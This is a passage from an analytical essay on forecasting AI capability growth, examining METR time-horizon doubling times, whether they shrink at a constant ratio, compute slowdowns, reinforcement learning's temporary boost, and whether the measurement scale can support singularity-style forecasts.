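Halving compute growth doubles the time left to reach the target. With constant doubling times, a horizon of ten work-years is still 37 months away in March 2028, so the slowdown delays the forecast by 37 months. With a ratio of 0.9, the horizon has passed five work-years by then and the target is less than a month away, so the slowdown hardly changes the date. A forecaster who expects shrinking doubling times can therefore accept everything Whitfill and colleagues say about compute after 2028 and still forecast a superhuman coder before the slowdown has much effect.

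In the last row, the ratio is 2 at the slowdown and 1 before and after it. A constant ratio above 1 would require compute growth to fall by the same percentage with every doubling, about 9% each time for a ratio of 1.1. There is no particular reason to expect budgets to produce such a regular decline. The argument from inputs supports doublings that lengthen when money or chips run short, but not the specific curve in Lifland and Jurkovic's subexponential scenario.

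### When AI supplies the research labour

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes a software-only singularity, an explosion in which AI improves its own software without needing more hardware. In the model, labour never limits progress, so even unlimited AI researchers would make no difference. The forecast holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

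They also tried a version with human researchers, in which compute and labour combine as E^(1−α) L^α. For OpenAI they used a labour share α of 0.67, a λ/β of 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as hiring continues at the same pace.

Having AI do the research changes the calculation more, because better algorithms increase the research labour available. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to compute times A, as in the earlier calculation, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ A^(αλ−β). Software progress alone can then become explosive if αλ exceeds β. With α at 0.67, λ/β would have to exceed 1.5, well above the estimate of 0.95.

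If these estimates are right, there is no explosion. Algorithmic progress settles at 2.6 times the growth rate of compute, up from 0.95 times, and the horizon grows 1.85 times as fast as in the original model. Doubling times shorten while AI takes over the research, then become constant again. A compute slowdown would still lengthen them in proportion.

However, the margin depends on compute remaining a bottleneck. If experiments needed hardly any compute, α would be close to 1 and the threshold for λ/β would fall from 1.5 to 1, just above 0.95. Estimates of these quantities are not accurate enough to show whether AI research is above or below that threshold.

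### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

Compute growth alone can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, while compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year. It attributes the faster growth to companies having found an easy source of progress that would soon run out.

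That source was reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems. Companies had mostly improved their models by pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pre-training compute grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but companies have increased it little since. They turned instead to reinforcement learning, and started with small budgets. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training.

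The Decoder reports that these stages typically used 10^23 to 10^24 operations in 2025, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26. Reinforcement learning could therefore grow at least a hundredfold before it used as much compute as a whole training run. Companies were increasing it tenfold every three to five months, which would close the gap in six to 15 months. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, so its growth would slow from 1,000-fold a year (tenfold every four months) to fourfold.

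OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so SemiAnalysis credits 18 months of its progress to reinforcement learning and other training after the pre-training stage. These large gains also took a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's benchmark results that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Such increases were practical only because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. Ord expects most further gains to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

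Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the link between reinforcement learning and the faster pace. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. The analysis can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra compute reasoning models use when answering, since companies increased both at about the same time.

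On this account, doubling times fell once and should rise again. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still leave horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have, so every later milestone would come two years earlier, even after the ratio returned to 1.

### Whether the slowdown has arrived

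So far growth has not slowed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, when METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too low, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Todd noted that the model's 80% horizon was on trend or slightly below it. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so time horizons can't show whether growth slowed later in the year.

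Other measurements show no return to the old pace. METR, for example, found a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

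OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. If the odds of success halve when task length doubles, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these gains imply a horizon that doubled roughly every 3.8 to 4.6 months. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the calculation is only suggestive, but the implied doubling time is well below seven months.

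The prediction for 2026 therefore looks wrong, and it is too early to judge the one for 2027. Another temporary boost may have replaced the first. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pre-training, and Todd infers from the price of Claude Mythos that it may be about five times as large as its predecessor. Companies can't repeat such increases indefinitely. But Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's speedup but could not explain why it has lasted.

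Anthropic's pace is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model. Since faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, the model can explain the speedup only by experimental compute, which Tadepalli also stresses. But if training compute C keeps growing fourfold a year and λ/β is 0.95, sustaining a 1.9-fold pace would require experimental compute to grow about 50-fold a year. A one-off purchase of experimental compute could raise the pace only for some months.

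OpenAI's index gives a very different result. A pace of 16.4 points a year instead of 14 would require experimental compute to grow only six- or sevenfold a year, which a company could plausibly manage for a while. The comparison is loose because 14 points a year was the pace of the whole field, not of OpenAI alone. The model's main prediction, that doublings lengthen when compute growth slows, remains untested because the slowdown in OpenAI's plans was not due until about 2028.

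## What the measured time horizons show about the ratio

The time horizons METR measures have doubled faster since 2024 than before. Either steadily shrinking doubling times or a one-time speedup would explain this. More measurements should eventually distinguish the two explanations, but METR's trend since 2023 on its TH1.1 suite rests on only 11 record-setting models, and its slope depends on which tasks METR gives them.

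### Estimates since March 2025

The original estimate was 212 days, or seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times on both suites:

| Models released | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the TH1.1 doubling time since 2019 relies on their old horizons. For more recent periods, doubling times are about a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1.0.

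Most of that difference comes from the tasks. METR also changed the software that runs them, but this had little effect. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on TH1.1, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55% and 11% higher, so the trend from old to new models became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers TH1.1 the better suite, but it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so neither figure is the true doubling time of AI capability.

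The 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days on TH1.0 and 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. METR warns that this overlap is not very reassuring. The intervals describe how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

The estimates also depend on when they were made. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's TH1.0 estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. Models released in the meantime, such as Claude Opus 4.5, probably explain part of the gap, and a different way of fitting the line may explain the rest.

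The latest estimate of the doubling time, from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, is 3.6 months (about 110 days) across the tasks of TH1.1 and TH2, METR's newest suite. This is between the two recent TH1.1 figures, so it doesn't clearly show that doubling times have kept shrinking since January.

### From doubling times to a ratio

If the doubling time falls from D₁ to D₂ over n doublings at a constant ratio, then D₂ = D₁rⁿ, and

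r = (D₂/D₁)^(1/n)

A fall from seven months to four over eight doublings gives a ratio of about 0.93. The result changes with the final doubling time, which depends on the suite and the dates, and with the number of doublings over which the fall took place:

| Doubling time falls from 7 months to | Over 4 doublings | Over 8 | Over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 months (TH1.0, since 2023) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
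| 4.3 months (TH1.1, since 2023) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 3.6 months (TH1.1 and TH2) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2.9 months (TH1.1, since 2024) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

These differences can change a forecast by several years. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four over the last four doublings, the singularity is a little over two years away. It is about four and a half years away if the fall took eight doublings, and more than nine years away if it took 16.

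The number of doublings is uncertain because the published figures are averages over long, overlapping periods. The seven-month figure covers six years, and the period since 2019 includes the period since 2023. Four of METR's models divide the record into stretches that don't overlap. Dividing the months between two releases by the number of doublings between their horizons gives:

| Stretch | Average doubling, TH1.0 | Average doubling, TH1.1 |
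|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.7 months | 7.3 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 6.9 months | 5.7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |

On TH1.0, the doubling time hardly changed for six years and then fell by almost half, which looks like a single change of pace. On TH1.1, the doubling time fell twice, which looks more like steady shrinking, but the ratio wasn't constant. It was about 0.96 between the first two periods and 0.88 between the last two.

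The two histories differ almost entirely because of GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes on TH1.0 and 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 run from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes on TH1.0 and from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes on TH1.1, so the measurements from either suite are compatible with both histories. Using only four models exaggerates the problem, because METR fits its own trend lines to more models, but those lines also became steeper when GPT-4's horizon fell.

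### Why a single change looks like steady shrinking

Suppose that on one path, the first four doublings take seven months each and all later ones take four. On another path, every doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, starting from 7.2 months. Both complete eight doublings in 44 months:

| Doublings completed | Single change | Ratio of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 26 months |
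| 6 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 8 | 44 months | 44 months |
| 12 | 60 months | 57 months |
| 16 | 76 months | 67 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 90 months |

During the first eight doublings, the paths are furthest apart after 28 months, when the horizon on the path with shrinking doubling times is about 1.4 times as long as on the other path. METR's estimate for GPT-5 on TH1.1 is 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, or roughly a factor of two in each direction. A handful of measurements that uncertain can't show a 40% difference that lasts only a few months.

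The two paths would begin to separate for good only after about eight doublings. Starting from four minutes, around GPT-4's level, eight doublings lead to a horizon of 17 hours. METR considers TH1.1 unreliable above 16 hours, so the suite stopped giving dependable measurements at about that point.

A new average doesn't determine the ratio either. In the earlier example with a ratio of 0.9, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 2.5 between March 2025 and November 2026, and the average is 3.6 months, the same as the latest METR figure. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would give the same average. To measure the ratio, METR would need precise horizons for several models within that period.

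### Which curves fit

A hyperbola fits poorly in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. Because a hyperbola has a ratio of 0.5, this is evidence against doubling times that halve at every step. Forecasters sometimes take it as evidence against superexponential growth in general, but the comparison doesn't test a ratio of 0.9, which produces a curve much closer to an exponential.

METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the rising part of such a curve is available, small differences in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

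Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagree. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that capabilities might plateau soon, though they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

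They don't state the height of the plateau, but a logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's TH1.0 horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that passes close to both is at about 115 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so it levels off a little below four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among their 15 models, had already reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same suite, although the lower bound of its confidence interval was 110 minutes.

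Claude Mythos Preview's result in the spring of 2026 ruled out the plateau. According to Naam, the model's 80% horizon was about four hours, and a model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon. If its success curve were as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, its 50% horizon would be four times as long, or about 16 hours. Switching to TH1.1 might raise the plateau by half, as it did GPT-5's horizon, but the plateau would still be far below Mythos Preview's 50% horizon.

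The logistic curve fitted the earlier models well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR uses the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in minutes. Underestimating GPT-4's five-minute horizon tenfold therefore adds less to the total error than missing GPT-5's horizon by 5%. The fit depends almost entirely on the newest models, so it can't test whether growth was exponential before them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their error with METR's isn't fair.

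They also propose a more detailed model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1. The inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Both forecasts were already too low in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, four times what seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give.

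The idea behind the model is still useful. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and finally stops. With a fixed set of components, doubling times therefore get longer after the first inflection point. They can get shorter if a new component appears, as reasoning did in 2024. On this view, further acceleration depends on another breakthrough of the same size, and Ge and colleagues say that nobody can tell from the horizons alone whether to expect one.

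*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* offers a more direct comparison. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit the TH1.1 data about equally well, but their average forecast dates for the 50% horizon differ:

| Shape of growth | One work-month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
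| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential, with a quadratic exponent | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law in the exponent | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The power-law version allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and the data favoured faster growth. This is some evidence that doubling times did not lengthen between 2023 and early 2026. The same analysis also included a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity barely moved from the value assumed before fitting, so the measurements contained almost no information about it. A singularity date calculated from METR's data therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

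Adding the models released before 2023 makes a single change of pace look more likely. The combined record has a kink that one smooth curve fits poorly, similar to the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. In a comment on the analysis, a METR researcher wrote that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would probably be an exponential and a power law that grows slightly faster.

titotal had made the same point in June 2025 by drawing several different histories of AI progress through the same measurements. More data have since ruled out some histories, such as an early plateau at four hours. But a constant ratio of 0.92 and a single change of pace in 2024 have both survived.

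### How uncertain the horizons are

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5, from two and a half months earlier, had the longest horizon METR had measured on TH1.1 when it introduced the suite, at 320 minutes (5.3 hours). If Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the horizon did not grow between the two models, and if it is at the top, the horizon doubled every three weeks.

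The interval stretches so far upwards because Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed few. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can complete and tasks it can't, to locate the horizon between them. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

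The long tasks added in TH1.1 had already lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But within months, models had become too capable for the new tasks to measure well.

METR can only partly make up for a shortage of long tasks by running the existing ones more often, because another attempt at the same task adds little new information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%.

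On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, but it makes the recent trend slightly less steep, and a forecaster testing whether doubling times are shrinking is looking for changes of about that size.

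The human times are also uncertain. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

The doubling time was much more stable and moved by less than 10%. But at r = 0.9, each doubling time is only 10% shorter than the last, so a 10% error is not small when measuring the ratio. Errors that affect only long tasks are the most troublesome because they change the newest models' horizons but not the older ones. If METR overestimated how long humans take on the 26 long tasks for which it has no measured human times, the newest models' horizons would be too long, and doubling times would seem to be shrinking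 when they weren't.

### How the AI 2027 curve has performed

The curve published with AI 2027 used 80% horizons. The table compares METR's measurements with predictions for a ratio of 0.9, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's model, and for the 0.85 implied by the graph's caption. Every prediction starts from 15 minutes in March 2025. The table also includes constant doublings of 4.5 months and the seven-month exponential that METR drew in March 2025:

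| Model | Measured | 7 months, r = 1 | 4.5 months, r = 1 | 4.5 months, r = 0.9 | 4.5 months, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25 min | 25 min | 32 min | 33 min | 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 27 or 42 min | 33 min | 51 min | 54 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | just over 1 hour | 45 min | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 4 hours | 54 min | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours |

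GPT-5's measured time horizon matched METR's exponential and was about a quarter below the curves with shrinking doubling times. The curves with ratios of 1 and 0.9 differ by less than a minute in August 2025, so the result was evidence against a first doubling as short as 4.5 months, not against the assumption that doubling times shrink.

Claude Opus 4.5 has two entries because its score depends on the task suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figure of 27 minutes, below the seven-month exponential. A METR researcher later gave a figure of 42 minutes, above that exponential, in the comments on the trajectory analysis. Both figures are well below the AI 2027 curves.

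Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes looks strangely low beside its 50% horizon of almost five hours, partly because METR's formula fits only two numbers for each model and can't adjust the top and bottom of the success curve separately. As METR explains, a model that gets better at tasks it still usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent check on the 50% horizon. The curve's steepness, β, was about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the two original horizons for Opus 4.5 imply about 0.6.

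In 2026, Opus 4.6 was still about two months behind the curve with a ratio of 0.9. Mythos Preview, released two months later, was more than two months ahead of that curve and five months ahead of constant 4.5-month doublings. This favours fast growth over slow growth, but one model that lies above every curve can't show which curve has the right shape, because a large jump from a single generation of models would look the same.

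The result is clearer for the March 2025 exponential, which doesn't reach four hours at the 80% level until July 2027, 15 months after Mythos Preview. The exponential is also too slow at the 50% level. Seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes give just under three hours in February 2026, whereas even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.3 hours. Growth has been faster than the long-run trend, so a forecaster who still prefers a constant doubling time needs one shorter than seven months.

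An exponential forecast also depends on where it starts. In early 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run pace implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. Starting from March 2025, the same pace implies only about eight hours. Cotra's figure is higher because it starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was already far above the old trend line. Restarting the exponential from each new record can hide that earlier exponential forecasts were too low.

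The score at the 80% level also depends on how the forecaster defines 80% success. The trajectory analysis gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks of any given length are much harder than others. METR's figure is 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that another statistical model, also for randomly picked tasks, gives recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement is partly about tasks without measured human times. A factor of two is one doubling, which is more than the gap between the AI 2027 curves and METR's measurements for most of the models in the table.

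There is also a dispute about which curve to score. titotal objected that the published curve did not represent the underlying model. Its caption gave a different ratio, and the graph showed only the scenario with shrinking doubling times. Both forecasters thought that scenario less likely than not, so the graph looked more aggressive than their overall forecast. But the full model also includes a research speed-up, which makes its curves somewhat steeper than the simple arithmetic in the table implies.

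The choice of inputs makes a large difference by late 2026. Naam reads the published graph as predicting tasks of several months by November 2026 and calls it badly wrong. With the model's central inputs, a ratio of 0.9 gives a time horizon of only 12 hours for that month, and a ratio of 0.85 gives 27 hours. A ratio of 0.85 with a first doubling shortened to four months gives 92 hours, more than half a work-month.

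METR's suite can't provide a reliable measurement for comparison, but Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam's figures imply a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models in the autumn, which is close to the curve with a ratio of 0.9 and far below the months that Naam reads from the graph. The conversion assumes that every doubling takes the same number of index points, so this isn't an independent test of the ratio.

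## Whether the measurement scale can support the forecast

If Naam's rule of thumb holds, and five index points always equal one doubling of the time horizon, then linear progress on the index is the same as exponential growth in time horizons. Choosing a different scale can therefore change the ratio a forecaster gets from the same AI systems.

### Scales with meaningful units

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses temperature to explain the problem. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, so it makes sense to say that one day warmed up twice as fast as another. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. That comparison requires a scale with a true zero, such as kelvin. Similarly, a claim that AI is accelerating requires a scale with equal units, and a claim that AI is twice as capable also requires a true zero.

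Human working time has both, and people outside the field understand it. But the hours describe tasks, and a system with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Lewis compares this to football. Running speed has good units, and faster runners tend to be better players, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better.

The hours also depend on whom METR times, but using faster or slower experts throughout would not change the doubling times or their ratio. Very long tasks are a more serious problem, because METR's tasks are all self-contained and most projects that last months involve other people. In his January note for METR, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR has no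 tasks that involve a conversation with a person.

Even with good units, how fast something appears to improve depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player three times as strong as another has three-to-one odds of winning. Since every 120 Elo points double the odds, a program that gains 60 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent double every two years. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord sees little agreement about which kind of scale is more natural for AI.

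### How rescaling changes the ratio

Suppose a forecaster uses the square root of the time horizon instead of the horizon itself. The square root doubles only when the horizon quadruples, so each doubling on the new scale takes two doublings on the old one, and a ratio of 0.9 becomes 0.9², or 0.81. In general, if H^c replaces the horizon H, the ratio becomes r^(1/c). In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes 4.5 months, different powers give:

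| Measure | First doubling | Ratio | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 2.3 months | 0.95 | 45 months |
| H | 4.5 months | 0.9 | 45 months |
| Square root of H | 8.6 months | 0.81 | 45 months |
| Tenth root of H | 29 months | 0.35 | 45 months |

Raising the measurement scale to a positive power doesn't change the date of the singularity, because a positive power of a number is infinite only if the number is. The ratio between successive doubling times can change, but a ratio of 1 stays at 1 and a ratio below 1 stays below 1. This rescaling therefore preserves the claim that doublings are getting shorter, but not the claim that each takes 10% less time than the last.

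Taking logarithms changes the growth curve more. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon counts the doublings completed, and this count also becomes infinite after 45 months. Ord points out that two measures always share a singularity date if each grows without limit whenever the other does. But the logarithm of a superexponential curve may not be superexponential. When capability grows as e^(0.05t²), as in Ord's earlier example, its logarithm grows only as the square of time, so the logarithm's doubling times get longer.

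On a logarithmic scale, a constant-ratio curve has doubling times that first lengthen and then shorten. With a ratio of 0.9, the number of completed doublings rises from one to two in 4.1 months, from two to four in 6.9, from four to eight in 10.2 and from eight to 16 in 11.0. The step to 32 then takes 6.8 months, and the step to 64 takes 1.5. Growth on this scale therefore looks subexponential for about three years, but this result depends on counting doublings from 15 minutes, since a logarithm has no true zero.

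On a scale with an upper limit, the infinity disappears. The next table follows the same forecast and adds the success rate on tasks of one work-month, assuming that success always falls with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Months from start | 80% horizon | Doublings completed | Success on one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 2.9 | 4% |
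| 24 | 38 hours | 7.2 | 47% |
| 36 | 5 work-years | 15.3 | 99.6% |
| 42 | 6,800 work-years | 25.7 | 99.9997% |
| 45 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Most of the change in the success rate would come in the second and third years, and hardly any in the last nine months, when the horizon goes from five work-years to infinity.

A forecaster could even choose a scale on which progress doesn't accelerate. If H₀ is the starting horizon, 1 − (H₀/H)^0.152 rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the 45 months. A change of scale can straighten any curve that keeps rising, so a claim that AI is accelerating means little without a reason to prefer one scale.

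### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A system that processes one form a minute and gets 10% of them wrong fails every ten minutes on average. If its error rate falls by one percentage point a month, the mean time between failures is 20 minutes after five months, 40 after seven and a half, and infinite after ten. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a constant ratio of 0.5, although accuracy rises at a steady rate. After ten months, the system processes forms perfectly but may be no better at anything else.

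Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from how they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. The infinity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

An infinite time horizon would be of the removable kind. In METR's formula, as the 50% horizon goes to infinity, the predicted success rate goes to 100% for tasks of any length. Ord concludes that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are. This is slightly too strong if the formula is wrong. The AI Futures Project thinks success might level off above 80% as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon would then be infinite without perfect reliability. Either way, the system could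 still lack creativity, be unable to learn on the job or need far more examples than a person does. Another system might also solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Something like this may already have happened on one type of software task. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tentatively estimates that the 50% horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. In two large projects, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. The post argues that horizons on such tasks are already growing superexponentially, because a system that can test its own work can keep finding and fixing its mistakes.

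The same systems' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle when Redwood Research tried to automate small research projects. The post gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Its author therefore expected extremely long horizons on one kind of task without expecting general capability at the same time.

A forecaster who treats the singularity date as the arrival of general AI assumes that an AI with an infinite time horizon would have general ability. Kwa finds the converse plausible, that an AI with general human-level ability would have an infinite time horizon. But the forecaster's assumption holds only if the skills in METR's tasks are sufficient for everything else. An infinite horizon also wouldn't necessarily start an intelligence explosion, because Ord's theorem requires generation times to shrink towards zero, and a system that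 can work on longer tasks doesn't necessarily work faster.

AI 2027 avoids the mistake because its milestone, the superhuman coder, needs only a finite horizon on coding tasks. But the steep part of the curve still affects the forecast, because with a ratio of 0.9 the horizon reaches ten work-years only eight months before the singularity.

### Lewis's argument against every scale

Lewis thinks no existing measure has a good vertical axis for AI capability. A score has to match the skill the test is meant to measure, and that skill has to match the capability people care about. Rough matches are enough to rank two systems, but comparing the sizes of two improvements requires both matches to be almost exact. If one student gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better.

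Lewis's main example against time horizons is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this upgrade added more capability than all earlier progress in computing and AI combined. Lewis acknowledges that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its horizon is very uncertain. But the same problem arises with any measure that grows exponentially, because every doubling adds as much as all the progress before it. Measuring in days instead of minutes, or counting from GPT-2 instead of zero, makes no real difference.

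Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may come from the people METR times. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability, which would fit psychologists' finding that the logarithms of people's response times roughly follow a bell curve. If so, a system that gets steadily better at harder tasks would have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's data fit this explanation, since each extra six percentage points of raw score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

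The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't solve the problem. It converts benchmark scores into capability using an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis notes that Epoch AI also tried a straight line with cut-off ends, which fitted equally well. The size of a unit is therefore partly a convention. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before uses a version of this index, so it depends on the same convention.

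Lewis also suggests that the faster progress since 2024 could be partly an artefact. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the others are chains of steps, which magnify small differences between models. For example, raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises the completion rate on 20-step tasks from 36% to 67%. If models improved steadily, progress would seem to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The index might have a similar bias, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks.

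Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the index may correctly account for the sharper benchmarks. If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for a constant ratio below 1, because moving to longer tasks would speed up measured progress once but would not keep shortening the doubling time.

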